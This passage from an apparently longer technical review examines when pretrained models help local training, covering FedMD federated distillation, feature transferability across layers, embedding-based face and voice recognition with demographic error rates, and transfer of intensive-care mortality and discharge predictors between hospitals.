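| Eight varied collections | 58.3 | 62.8 | 66.8 | 57.4 | 80.6 |
| Household and office objects | 63.8 | 53.5 | 65.0 | 72.2 | 82.1 |

In the last row, fine-tuning without a correction was worse than not training at all. In the middle row, the correction from the trial run did worse than no correction. A participant cannot tell in advance which case applies without collecting some examples of the missing labels.

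All this applies only to labels that the public model had already learned. A label missing from both the public and the local data cannot be restored. More elaborate methods are also at risk. *DeFed-GMM-DaDiL* (2026), on adapting models from several sources at once, warns that overlooking missing labels can misalign the sources with the local data and make the transfer harmful.

### FedMD step by step

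Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, tested new local labels with very few examples. Their ten participants stand for businesses or hospitals that each design their own network and don't want to reveal it. Networks of different shapes have no common set of weights to average, so the participants exchange predictions instead. The procedure has six steps:

1. Each participant trains its own network on a public set of labelled images until it stops improving.
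2. It continues training on its private images. The result is a personal model.
3. It runs this model on 5,000 randomly chosen public images and sends the scores for every label to a server.
4. The server averages the ten participants' scores for each image.
5. Each participant downloads the averages and trains its network to imitate them on the same public images.
6. It returns to its private images for a few more passes.

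The participants repeat the last four steps for many rounds. Only the first two steps are part of starting from a public model and then training alone. The rest is a form of federated learning in which participants send scores instead of the usual weight changes.

*Training Heterogeneous Client Models using Knowledge Distillation in Serverless Federated Learning* (2024) explains that in FedMD each network needs an output for every public label as well as every private one. With ten public digits and six private letters, that makes sixteen outputs, so a picture of a 6 also receives a score for "b". If one network has learned from its private examples that a "b" has a tall stem, its scores for "b" will be higher on 6s with tall strokes. Another network can learn this pattern by training to match those scores, without receiving the private letters.

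Such an exchange can work even when the public images share no labels with the private ones. *FedAUXfdp* (2022), which describes a related method, reports robust results when participants with ten kinds of object shared predictions on pictures of completely different kinds. The participants also started from features learned without labels from part of the public collection.

Li and Wang ran four tests. The public images were either MNIST, which has handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The private images were handwritten letters from FEMNIST or photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object in 20 broader groups. The last column of the table gives the range of accuracies, from the worst of the ten networks to the best, when Li and Wang pooled everyone's private data.

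| Public images | Private task | Private examples per label | Accuracy with pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters "a" to "f", mixed writers | 3 | 87.5–90.3% |
| Digits | Letters from one writer, tested on all writers | About 20 | 82.5–90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Six kinds of object | 3 | 77.8–84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Six broad groups, one kind seen from each | 20 | 47.8–59.1% |

Each participant had 18 private images, three for each of six labels. The photograph task was easier than that small number suggests, because the six kinds of object hardly resemble one another. In the dataset's standard numbering, they are apples, babies, chairs, porcupines, the sea and sunflowers.

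According to the abstract, collaboration raised accuracy by an average of 20% over what was possible without it and brought the networks to within a few per cent of the pooled-data results. Li and Wang do not say whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points, and they show the results for single networks only as curves. A large gain from sharing is plausible because each network started with three examples per label, and pooling gave it ten times as much private data.

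### Wolves and lions

The test in the last row of the table is the hardest. In training, each participant sees only one kind of object from each broad group, and must then sort all kinds into the right groups. Li and Wang's example is a participant who has seen only wolves and has to label lions as large carnivores. (The groups they list for the test appear to run from aquatic mammals to household electrical devices, so the wolves and lions illustrate the rule and were probably not in the test itself.)

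The participant has examples of "large carnivore", so the label is not quite missing locally, but the examples lack most of the variety within it. Ye and colleagues call this feature condition skew. The inputs that share a label are distributed differently across participants, or P_i(x|y) ≠ P_j(x|y), as when one participant's dogs are mostly Shiba Inus and another's are mostly huskies. The practical danger is the same as with a missing label, because testing on held-back wolves would give an excellent score without measuring performance on lions.

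Local training on pictures of wolves cannot teach a model whether lions belong in the same group, because the groups are partly a convention. The public features might help if they place lions near wolves, but a network trained on CIFAR-10 has learned to tell cats from dogs, so it may well separate lions from wolves too. The information has to come from participants whose data include correctly labeled lions.

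The task is hard even with everyone's data pooled, when no network reached 60% accuracy, though guessing would give about 17%. One network, the simplest of the ten, did consistently better with FedMD than with the pooled data, where it had the lowest score, 47.8%. Perhaps a small network learns more from the averaged scores of stronger networks than from the raw labels, but Li and Wang don't explain the result.

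Averaging has a weakness when participants have seen such different things, because a network trained on wolves still sends a score for every image, including those on which it is guessing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2024) argue in *Selective knowledge sharing for privacy-preserving federated distillation without a good teacher* that such predictions can be misleading and degrade everyone's model, and they propose sharing only those that pass a test of accuracy and precision. Li and Wang had a similar problem. Very weak networks lowered the group's performance when all networks counted equally, and in the photograph tests they reduced the weight of two of the ten.

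### The baseline that FedMD lacks

In the abstract, "without collaboration" refers to a network trained on the public images and then on the private ones. Li and Wang trained no network on the private images alone, so their 20% measures what sharing scores adds to fine-tuning, and the study cannot show whether learning digits first helped any participant recognise letters. With 18 images, a network starting from random weights would probably do badly, but nobody measured how badly, or whether a simpler classifier would have done better than both that network and the fine-tuned one. The result is harder to guess for the participants with about 20 examples per label.

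A later paper, *FedHe* (2021), compares FedMD with participants who train only on their own data. However, it takes FedMD's public data from the same training set as the private data, using a tenth of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The public and private labels therefore match, so the comparison does not cover public digits with private letters.

### How far features carry over

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) made the missing comparison on a much larger dataset in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split ImageNet's 1,000 labels into two disjoint halves and trained an eight-layer network on the first half. They then copied its first few layers into a new network, randomly initialized the rest and trained it on the second half. They compared this network with one trained from scratch on the second half, which corresponds to a local-only model with about 645,000 examples.

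When the division was random, the halves were fairly similar. Each received six or seven of ImageNet's 13 members of the cat family, for example. Accuracy was about 8 points below training from scratch when the first seven layers were copied and frozen and only the output layer learned. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put 551 man-made things in one half and 449 natural things in the other, the loss grew to about 25 points.

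Part of the loss comes from splitting the network rather than from changing the labels. As a control, they copied layers from a network trained on the same half, froze them and retrained the rest. Accuracy still dropped when the split was in the middle of the network, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other in ways that the new upper layers could not relearn. At the sixth and seventh layers this effect faded, and most of the loss came from features being specific to their original labels.

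Training the copied layers as well reversed the result. The fine-tuned networks beat training from scratch by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 points when they started with at least five copied layers. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, since networks that started with layers copied from a network trained on their own half, and trained just as long, did not improve in the same way. So starting from a public model trained on entirely different labels can help even a participant with hundreds of thousands of examples, provided the whole network is fine-tuned. Yosinski and colleagues report this comparison only for the random halves, so it remains open how well a model trained on man-made things would have done on natural ones after fine-tuning.

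Features from the distant half did beat random ones, but this result is weaker than it sounds. The comparison network's lower layers were frozen at random values, whereas a participant training alone would train them. With three or more layers frozen this way, the network did little better than guessing.

Training alone can also fail completely when there is too little data. In a side experiment on all 1,000 labels, a network trained from scratch got 55.2% right with up to 1,300 examples per label and 38.4% with 250. With 100 it got 0.1%, no better than guessing. The training settings suited the full dataset, so better ones might have improved that result.

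### What later work changed

The 2014 results suggest that features become gradually more specialised with each layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found a sharper break, using almost the same pair of datasets as FedMD. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then, at each layer in turn, fitted a new output layer to ten kinds of object from CIFAR-100. In a 19-layer network, the first seven or eight layers accounted for nearly all the accuracy on CIFAR-10. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, compressed the features to about ten independent directions, the same as the number of public labels. That is enough to separate the public labels, but the compression removes much of the information that would separate new ones. Accuracy on the new objects was usually highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell after it.

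Public data with fewer labels produced longer tunnels. FedMD's networks had only two to four convolutional layers, so they may have been too shallow to have this problem, but a participant who downloads a deep network trained on ten labels should expect it.

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), Harun, Lee and colleagues showed that tunnels are common in small experiments and avoidable in large ones. They trained 64 networks, varying the images and the design, and fitted 8,604 output layers at different depths. In 39 networks, the last usable layer kept less than 80% of the accuracy that the best layer reached on new data. Four networks lost almost none. The number of public labels had the largest effect on how much accuracy was kept. Spreading 10,000 images over 100 labels worked much better than spreading the same number over ten. Adding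 images for the same labels had little effect. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the share of accuracy kept from 64% to 78%.

Most of the widely used models trained on all of ImageNet had no tunnel, but networks trained on the CIFAR collections always had one. Harun and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from such small images. Their warning also applies to FedMD and to any pessimistic conclusions about new labels drawn from CIFAR alone. The lesson for a coordinator is to collect many classes before collecting many examples of each.

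Larger public datasets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested 15 large vision models on 18 image collections. They fitted a new output layer at different positions in each network, covering nearly 90,000 combinations of model, dataset and position. On photographs of flowers, one widely used model scored 99.6% from its last layer, and using the best position instead added 0.1 points. On quick hand-drawn doodles, the same model scored 59.6% from its last layer, and the best position added 8.4 points. Across collections, the choice of position mattered more when the new data were harder for the models (a rank correlation of 0.87). Models trained on more images gained less from using the best position.

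Some private data differ too much from the public data for any position in the model to give good results. On RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells, the same model scored 4.8% from the last layer and 10.2% from the best position. Odonnat and colleagues didn't train a network from scratch, so even these low scores don't show that a laboratory with its own labelled cells would do better training alone.

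Their experiments also show when the weakness of the last layers matters. Before fine-tuning, when the local data was very unlike the public data, accuracy peaked somewhere in the middle of the network. After fine-tuning, it again rose steadily to the last layer. The weakness is therefore a risk for participants who freeze the network and train only a new output layer, as people with few examples tend to do. Similarly, according to *Partial Is Better Than All* (2021), the existing features can be enough for new labels within the same kind of image, but a different kind of image requires retraining more layers.

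A participant who must freeze the network can attach the new output layer at another position. The gains above are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues used the test results to find the best position, and someone with three examples per label has almost no data for choosing one. Odonnat and colleagues also tried the same position for every model and dataset, just after the feed-forward activation in the final block. It beat the usual position in 63.7% of cases and recovered about 42% of the possible gain.

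## Faces and voices the public model has never met

In 2017, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues expected their scheme to work for detecting faces or speakers, but doubted that it could recognise particular ones. Face detection only requires deciding whether a picture contains a face, and what counts as a face is the same on every phone. To recognise a face, the model must decide whose it is, and the people in an owner's photos are not in the coordinator's training data.

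The prediction is right about a classifier with a fixed list of names. Suppose a coordinator trains a network to recognise 1,000 volunteers. Its output layer can choose only among those names, so a picture of the phone owner's sister gets the name of the volunteer she most resembles. The owner could replace the output layer, as with digits and letters. But the owner would then have to collect examples of every friend and retrain whenever a new one appeared, and the network would still give a stranger in the background a friend's name.

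Phones nevertheless recognise faces and voices every day. Their networks measure how alike two faces or two recordings are, which also works for people who were not in the training data. The technique predates 2017. In his talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) illustrates it with DeepFace, a network from 2014.

### Keeping the network and discarding the names

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that such a network computes from one face or one recording. Embeddings should be close together for two pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people.

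One way to build an embedding network is to train an ordinary classifier and remove its last layer. *Personalized Hey Siri* (2018) describes how Apple did this for the phrase that wakes its voice assistant. Its researchers trained a network to tell 16,000 users apart, using about 150 recordings from each. They then removed the output layer and used the 100 numbers computed by the layer below as the embedding. Features that separate 16,000 voices will usually also separate the voices of new customers who were not in the training data.

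An ordinary classifier has little reason to go on improving once the right name is clearly ahead, so different people can end up with embeddings that are too close together. A *margin loss* demands a wider gap. Apple used one in 2021 for the network that recognises people in its Photos app. Each person in the training data has an anchor, a trainable list of numbers that ends up near the centre of that person's embeddings. Let θ_y be the angle between a face's embedding and the correct anchor, and θ_j the angle to the anchor of another person j. In its basic form, the loss is

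L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_j e^(s·cos θ_j) ) ],

where s is a scaling constant and m is the margin. (Apple's version also gives more weight to the wrong anchors that are hardest to tell from the right one.)

In an example with s = 10 and one other person, a face lies 40° from its own anchor and 60° from the other person's. Without a margin, the loss is 0.07, so training has almost nothing left to correct. With a margin of 30°, the formula treats the face as if it were 70° from its own anchor. The loss is then 1.77, so training keeps pulling the face towards its own anchor and away from the other. The phone needs only the finished network, because the owner's friends have no anchors.

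### Enrolment and the threshold

To enrol a person, the device computes embeddings from a few samples and stores them. It then compares each new embedding with the stored ones, often by *cosine similarity*:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The device accepts the best match if its similarity is above a threshold and otherwise treats the person as unknown.

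In a small example, each embedding has three numbers and a length of 1. Ana has enrolled with (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and Ben with (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). A photo's score for each person is its average similarity to that person's two samples. A clear new photo of Ana has the embedding (0.96, 0.28, 0), which scores 0.96 and 0.936 against her samples, or 0.948 on average. A dark photo of her has the embedding (0.64, 0.48, −0.6), and a stranger's photo has (0.6, 0.64, 0.48).

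| New photo | Score for Ana | Score for Ben | Result at threshold 0.8 | Result at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, clear | 0.948 | 0.084 | Ana | Ana |
| Ana, dark | 0.720 | −0.396 | Unknown (wrong) | Ana |
| Stranger | 0.732 | 0.624 | Unknown | Ana (wrong) |

A classifier with only the labels Ana and Ben would have to assign one of them to the stranger. A threshold allows the answer "unknown", but no threshold classifies all three photos correctly, because the stranger's photo scores higher than the dark photo of Ana.

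Enrolling more people also gives a stranger more chances to match somebody. If the probability of a false match with any one person is p, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match among N people is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In Grother's example, a casino has 500 people on its watch list. With p at one in a million, about one innocent visitor in 2,000 would match somebody on the list.

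### A voice trigger for one owner

On an iPhone, a shared detector first detects whether anybody has said "Hey Siri". The detector alone would also respond to other people in the room, so Apple added a second check on who is speaking. During set-up, the owner says five phrases and the phone stores their embeddings. When the detector is triggered, the phone computes the average cosine similarity between the new recording's embedding and all the stored ones, and wakes if it is above a threshold. The phone adds each accepted embedding to the owner's profile until the profile holds 40.

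The network's weights never change on the phone. The phone keeps the audio of the stored phrases so that it can rebuild the profile if Apple sends out a better network in an update.

Apple tested the speaker check on 200 users. The best network had an equal error rate of 4.3%, meaning that at one particular threshold the check would reject 4.3% of the owner's attempts and accept 4.3% of other people's. An older linear method had a rate of 8.0%. In a test of the complete system, the phone missed 5.2% of the owner's requests, accepted 3.2% of other people's and woke about once a month to speech that did not contain the phrase. The 200 users ranged widely in pitch, but Apple reports only the overall rate, so large differences between voices could go unseen.

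Apple trained the starting model here on recordings of its own users, so the model is not public in the usual sense. Every phone receives a model trained on other customers' speech.

Apple described a newer version for iOS 17, which also responds to "Siri" alone. One speaker network now serves all languages. Training on all of them together improved accuracy everywhere, even where Apple already had plenty of local recordings. Apple also changed the training loss to resemble the phone's task of accepting or rejecting one speaker. It gives no error rates for this version.

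Enrolment can improve detection as well. Nayak, Higuchi and colleagues note in *Improving Voice Trigger Detection with Metric Learning* that a shared trigger detector typically does worse on groups with little training data, such as people with accents. Their detector also compares each new recording with a few that the same speaker has already made. It rejected 38% fewer genuine requests than the shared detector used as is, without being retrained for each speaker.

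### Faces in a photo library

A photo library is harder because nobody enrols. The phone has to work out for itself which people keep appearing. Apple describes the process in its 2021 article:

1. One network finds the faces and upper bodies in each picture, and two others compute their embeddings.
2. Overnight, while the phone charges, a first round of clustering groups only very close matches. It uses upper bodies, and therefore clothes, only to compare pictures from the same occasion.
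3. A second round merges these groups by face alone, so that it can link pictures taken on different days.
4. The largest groups become a gallery of people the owner photographs often, and the owner can give them names.
5. The phone compares each new face with several typical examples of each person, and either assigns it to somebody in the gallery or leaves it unknown.

This removes most of the labelling that holds back local training on phones. The phone can group the pictures before the owner has named anybody, and a single name can then label hundreds of them.

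Apple trained the face network from random weights. Some of its most useful training pictures came from paid participants around the world, chosen to cover different ages, genders and ethnicities. The article gives the accuracy for the worst and best subsets of a large test set:

| Training method | Worst subset | Best subset |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Margin loss with more weight on hard cases | 0.68 | 0.84 |
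| The same, with randomly altered training pictures | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Better training raised accuracy and narrowed the gap from 43 points to 10. The very low scores in the first row may partly reflect failed training, since Apple notes that margin losses of this kind can have trouble converging on small networks. Apple doesn't say who was in the worst subset or exactly how it defined accuracy.

The basic arrangement is still in use. According to Apple's *Photos & Privacy*, dated December 2025, the phone recognises and groups faces locally, and Apple does not use customers' photos for research. Apple disputes that this requires consent under Illinois's biometric privacy law. MLex's *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature* (2025) summarises its argument that the album involves no biometrics and does not determine anybody's actual identity. A federal judge has since allowed a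 lawsuit over the album to proceed as a class action, according to *Illinois Photos.app People Album Lawsuit* (2026).

Face ID, which unlocks the phone, is a separate system with a much stricter standard. According to Apple's January 2026 security guide, the probability that a random person could unlock someone's phone is less than one in a million. Apple developed the networks with over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from consenting participants.

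### One threshold, very different error rates

A low average rate of false matches can hide high rates for some groups. For *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial face recognition algorithms for such differences. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm so that, overall, three in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a match. It then measures the false match rate for pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

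Grother shows how widely the rates can vary for one algorithm, submitted by the company Innovatrics in 2023:

| Both people in the pair are | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

At these rates, the formula for several enrolled people gives a similar stranger about a 0.2% chance of matching at least one of 30 Polish men in a phone's gallery, and about a 34% chance with 30 older Nigerian women. iPhones use a different algorithm, so these are not estimates for them, but a gap like this can occur when a coordinator picks one threshold for everybody. Family albums are also hard for any algorithm because relatives tend to look alike. Apple warns that false matches with Face ID are more likely for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13.

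According to NIST, training an algorithm on too few pictures of a group can raise its false match rate for that group, because the group's scores are then higher than those of others. Grother observed that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. A shortage of training pictures is unlikely to be the only cause, since for most algorithms false match rates also vary with sex and age. Algorithms can be accurate without large gaps between groups. In 2019, NIST found that the most equitable algorithms for searching a database were also among the most accurate.

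The coordinator could raise the threshold until the worst-affected group is safe, but phones would then reject more genuine matches for everybody. A separate threshold for each owner would be better but is hard to choose. The phone can measure how high its owner scores from the enrolment samples, but, as with a missing local label, it has no examples of strangers who resemble the owner, so it can't measure how high they would score. The coordinator could send other people's embeddings with the network so that each phone could measure this, provided they included enough people like its owner.

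The harm from a false match depends on how face recognition is used. In a photo album, a false match puts a cousin in the wrong group, but in police work false matches have led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

### Ageing faces and bad samples

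Enrolment samples go out of date, especially for young people. Grother reports a test of a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI on border photographs, with 1.6 million people enrolled. Ten years after enrolment, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had enrolled as young teenagers. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, and some other algorithms did much better with teenagers.

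A phone scans its owner's face every day, so it can adapt to gradual changes in appearance. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new embedding and use it for a limited number of further matches. If a face narrowly fails to match and the owner immediately enters the passcode, Face ID captures the face again and adds it to the stored data. The passcode serves as a label confirming that the face belongs to the owner.

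The voice trigger described in 2018 had no such confirmation and added whatever it accepted to the profile. Apple warns that a few early mistakes could corrupt the profile. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a housemate usually averages 0.55 against the owner's five phrases. One day the housemate scores 0.61, and the phone adds that recording to the profile. If the housemate's recordings score 0.9 against each other, the next ordinary attempt will average (5 × 0.55 + 0.9)/6, or about 0.61, and also be accepted. Starting with five phrases known to come from the owner reduces this risk. But people usually record them somewhere quiet, and Apple found that recognition remained difficult in cars, wind and large echoing rooms.

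Bad pictures cause both kinds of error. NIST gives the example of a camera that underexposes dark skin, which makes the system miss genuine matches. Very small pictures can also make a network match two different people, as Grother shows with a face 32 pixels by 24. This is why Apple's Photos app keeps unclear faces out of the gallery.

### When changing the weights would help

Apple's systems personalise by changing the stored embeddings, not the network. In the terms of the earlier cases, the participant uses the as-is model with a few local examples to compare against. The 2017 prediction was therefore too pessimistic about recognition, though the method that works differs from the local retraining that Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues had proposed.

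Training alone is a weak alternative for the voice trigger because the owner's five phrases contain no other voices. A network trained only on them could accept every speaker and still make no errors on its training data. Fine-tuning the shared network on the same five phrases has a similar weakness, because the easiest way to bring the owner's recordings closer together is to give every recording the same embedding, whoever is speaking.

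Fine-tuning could help when the network gives two people overlapping embeddings, as it did with the stranger and the dark photo of Ana. Moving the threshold can't separate them, but learning different features might. The participant would need correctly named pictures of several people, which a well-organised photo library could supply. Apple's articles do not test this, so it is unclear how often the gain would justify the risk of making the network worse at recognising people who appear later.

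Apple does its fine-tuning centrally, for tasks that are the same for every user. Its researchers improved the shared trigger detector by taking a network trained on general speech sounds and fine-tuning it on a relatively small amount of trigger-phrase data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they also improved recognition of masked faces centrally, by drawing artificial masks on the training pictures. A single owner's photo library would rarely have contained enough masked faces to train on.

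## Intensive-care predictions moved between hospitals

Hospital records already contain the labels for intensive-care predictions, since they show which patients died and when the others left. But patients, equipment and working habits differ between hospitals, so a model trained at one may predict poorly at another.

In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) took two neural networks trained in Boston and tested them on records from Amsterdam, Bern and many hospitals across the United States. They also trained local-only models in each place to compare with the models that started from Boston.

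The Boston records come from MIMIC-IV, a database of real intensive-care stays with the patients' identities removed. Researchers can use it once they obtain credentials and accept its terms, so the starting model is more public than the Leuven gait model.

### Two predictions, five ways to make them

The system, PADS (Patient Outcome Assessment and Decision Support), has one network that predicts death in intensive care and another that predicts discharge within 48 hours. Both use the same 16 inputs over a 48-hour window. Eleven of these change during the stay, such as blood pressure, kidney function and the doses of drugs that support the circulation. The other five are about age, existing illnesses and type of admission. The developers kept the list short so that any unit with electronic records could use the system (Pardo, Gómez and colleagues, *Combining Predictive Models of Mortality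 and Time-to-Discharge for Improved Outcome Assessment*, 2025).

Each network starts with an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer, which processes the 48 hours in order. At every hour, it uses the new measurements to update 100 numbers that summarise the hours so far. After the last hour, a few small layers turn these numbers into a probability.

For each outside database, Pardo and colleagues compared the unchanged Boston model, a model trained only on local data, and three ways of fine-tuning the Boston model. Full fine-tuning retrained all the weights, the second method retrained only the final layers, and the third retrained only the LSTM layer.

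The training sets contained about 80% of the stays in each database, and the test sets contained the rest. There were 6,609 training stays in Amsterdam, 7,320 in Bern and 62,265 in eICU, the American database.

Their scores are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROCs). The AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if a model gives risks of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who survived, it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every risk would leave the score unchanged, since only the order counts. A model can therefore have an excellent AUROC even if the risks it predicts are much too high or too low.

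### Mortality

These are the AUROCs for predicting death. The local-only column gives the median of four or five runs from different random starts, with the worst run in brackets.

| Database | As-is | Local-only | Full fine-tuning | Final layers only | LSTM layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.963 (0.953) | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.973 |
| eICU | 0.834 | 0.950 (0.773) | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
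| Bern | 0.868 | 0.971 (0.714) | 0.986 | 0.977 | 0.975 |

In Amsterdam, the Boston model did no better than guessing when used unchanged, and full fine-tuning raised its score to 0.974. A network trained only on Amsterdam data reached 0.963, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on local data. Starting from the Boston model added about 0.01.

The advantage over a typical local-only run was similarly small elsewhere, at 0.005 in eICU and 0.015 in Bern. In eICU, the local-only median is well inside the fully fine-tuned model's 95% interval (0.947 to 0.963). All three differences favour the Boston start, so it probably helps a little.

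The as-is scores in eICU and Bern are more in line with other work. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) compares local and outside models on three intensive-care tasks, and the local models performed better on all of them. Mortality models moved from another hospital to MIMIC-IV lost 0.06 to 0.12 AUROC, depending on the kind of model.

### When training from scratch collapses

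The benefit of starting from the Boston model is larger in the worst runs. In eICU and Bern, one local-only run in four failed to learn properly and predicted the average risk for nearly every patient. One of the five runs on the Boston data failed the same way, scoring 0.61 while the other four scored around 0.93. No run failed in Amsterdam, where 17% of the test patients died, compared with less than 10% in the other databases.

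When deaths are rare, a network can reduce its error quickly by predicting a low risk for everybody, and an unlucky random start may leave it stuck making that prediction. The weights from Boston already separate sicker patients from healthier ones, so fine-tuning starts well past that stage. Pardo and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by making errors on the rare outcome count for more, equally in all the retrained models. They did not test other remedies, such as a different way of choosing the random weights.

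The evidence for stability is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers ran each fine-tuned model only once, after checking in one case that a new random seed made little difference. On the databases where failures occurred, three of the 13 local-only runs failed. If fine-tuning had the same failure rate, there would still be about a 9% chance that nine runs would all succeed.

A hospital could also catch a bad run itself and train again. A run that scores 0.71 when similar runs score 0.97 is easy to spot on held-back patients, and retraining a network this small takes little compute. Starting from the Boston model avoids the need for this, which matters most to a hospital with too few deaths in its held-back data to notice a bad run.

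### Why the LSTM layer mattered more

In Amsterdam and eICU, retraining only the LSTM layer worked about as well as retraining everything, while retraining only the final layers was worse by 0.048 and 0.024, respectively. Pardo and colleagues conclude that a new hospital needs to adapt the part of the network that processes patterns over time. In Bern, however, retraining only the final layers worked marginally better than retraining only the LSTM layer.

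Only the LSTM layer receives the measurements, and retraining the final layers can't recover what it leaves out, as with the digits and letters. The fully fine-tuned models came to rely on different inputs: mostly blood pressure, oxygenation and level of consciousness in Amsterdam, but type of admission and level of consciousness in eICU.

Image classifiers behave similarly. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the best layers to retrain depend on what has changed. For corrupted images, where the change is in the inputs, retraining only the first few layers worked best.

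The LSTM layer's size is another possible reason. By the usual formula, an LSTM layer with 16 inputs and 100 units has 46,800 weights, while the final layers have about 2,250 in total. Retraining the LSTM layer therefore means retraining about 95% of the network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the layer's position from the effect of its size.

### Discharge

For discharge, local-only training did slightly better than full fine-tuning in all three outside databases. The last column comes from a second analysis, where a positive number means training from scratch did better.

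| Database | As-is | Local-only | Full fine-tuning | Difference when whole stays are resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.651 | 0.823 | 0.815 | −0.017 (−0.025 to −0.009) |
| eICU | 0.552 | 0.716 | 0.698 | +0.005 (0.002 to 0.008) |
| Bern | 0.570 | 0.759 | 0.734 | Not tested |

The second analysis was necessary because each stay supplied several 48-hour windows to the discharge test, about 3.5 on average in eICU. Windows from the same stay resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of windows from separate patients. To estimate the uncertainty, Pardo and colleagues scored the models on many random redraws of the test data, this time drawing whole stays instead of single windows. The remaining differences were small and not all in the same direction. There was no clear difference on the Boston data.

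Drawing whole stays normally widens the margin of error without changing the difference much, so the change of sign in Amsterdam is odd. The local-only column averages several runs, while the second analysis may have used only one, which could explain the change. Local-only discharge scores varied more in Amsterdam than elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.025.

Pardo and colleagues therefore claim no accuracy advantage for either method. They still advise hospitals to train the discharge model locally, because training from scratch was stable for this task and did about as well, and because discharge timing depends on how each hospital manages its beds.

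There is good evidence that a shortage of ward beds often delays discharge from intensive care. In *Delay of transfer from the intensive care unit* (2019), about a quarter of the 1,312 patients who were ready to leave had to wait, 91.7% of them because no suitable ward bed was free. *Assessment of Costs of Avoidable Delays in Intensive Care Unit Discharge* (2020) reports that most patients waited, often for more than a day and most commonly for a ward bed. None of the 16 inputs to PADS records whether a bed is free.

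This explains why starting from a Boston discharge model helps little in Amsterdam. It doesn't show that doing so hurts, and in the second analysis it helped slightly. For a hospital with thousands of records, local training is a reasonable choice, mainly because it is simpler and loses little or no accuracy.

### Does the pattern hold for other models?

Pardo and colleagues conclude that mortality models transfer between hospitals and discharge models do not. A Canadian study found nearly the opposite. In *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction*, Mutnuri, Stelfox and colleagues (2024) trained networks on private records from 15 units in Alberta, released the weights, and fine-tuned them on an older version of the Boston database. For death within 30 days, fine-tuning beat training the same network from scratch when both used up to half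 of the Boston training data, but did worse when both used three quarters or more. For length of stay in intensive care, which also depends on free beds, fine-tuning still did better with all the data.

With a quarter of the data, the typical error in predicting length of stay was 2.28 days after fine-tuning and 3.85 days for the network trained from scratch. But lasso regression, a simple linear method, had an error of 2.42 days using the same local data. The network had seven hidden layers and probably trained badly from a random start. Much of the gain may therefore come from fixing that problem, as it did for PADS on mortality, and have little to do with patterns in Alberta's patients that also apply to Boston's.

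The benefit of pre-training can differ even between two kinds of mortality prediction. In *SLICES*, Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026) found that pre-training on unlabelled records narrowly improved predictions of death in hospital, while a model trained from scratch was better at predicting death within the next day. Knowing whether a task depends on the patient's body or on how the ward is organised allows a sensible first guess about transfer, but the network, the baseline and the amount of data can all matter more.

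### Predicting death at the end of the stay

The mortality scores above 0.95 all come from the last 48 hours of each stay, and a doctor can't know in advance which hours those will be. The test also compares patients about to die with patients about to go to a ward, two very different groups.

Pardo and colleagues moved the window back to see how much this mattered. The AUROCs of the fully fine-tuned models fell steadily:

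| Database | End of stay | 24 hours earlier | 72 hours earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.974 | 0.906 | 0.772 |
| eICU | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.768 |
| Bern | 0.986 | 0.824 | 0.729 |

Training had used only final windows, so a network trained for early warning might do better. The earlier windows also leave out patients with shorter stays.

The display that clinicians would see gave even less warning. It combines both networks and puts each patient in one of four states, one of which is death within 48 hours. Depending on the database, 54% to 85% of patients who died never entered that state permanently. For those who did, the median warning was one to four hours. The networks ranked patients much better than these figures suggest, but the display applied fixed cut-offs to badly calibrated probabilities, which Pardo and colleagues recommend correcting with each hospital's own records.

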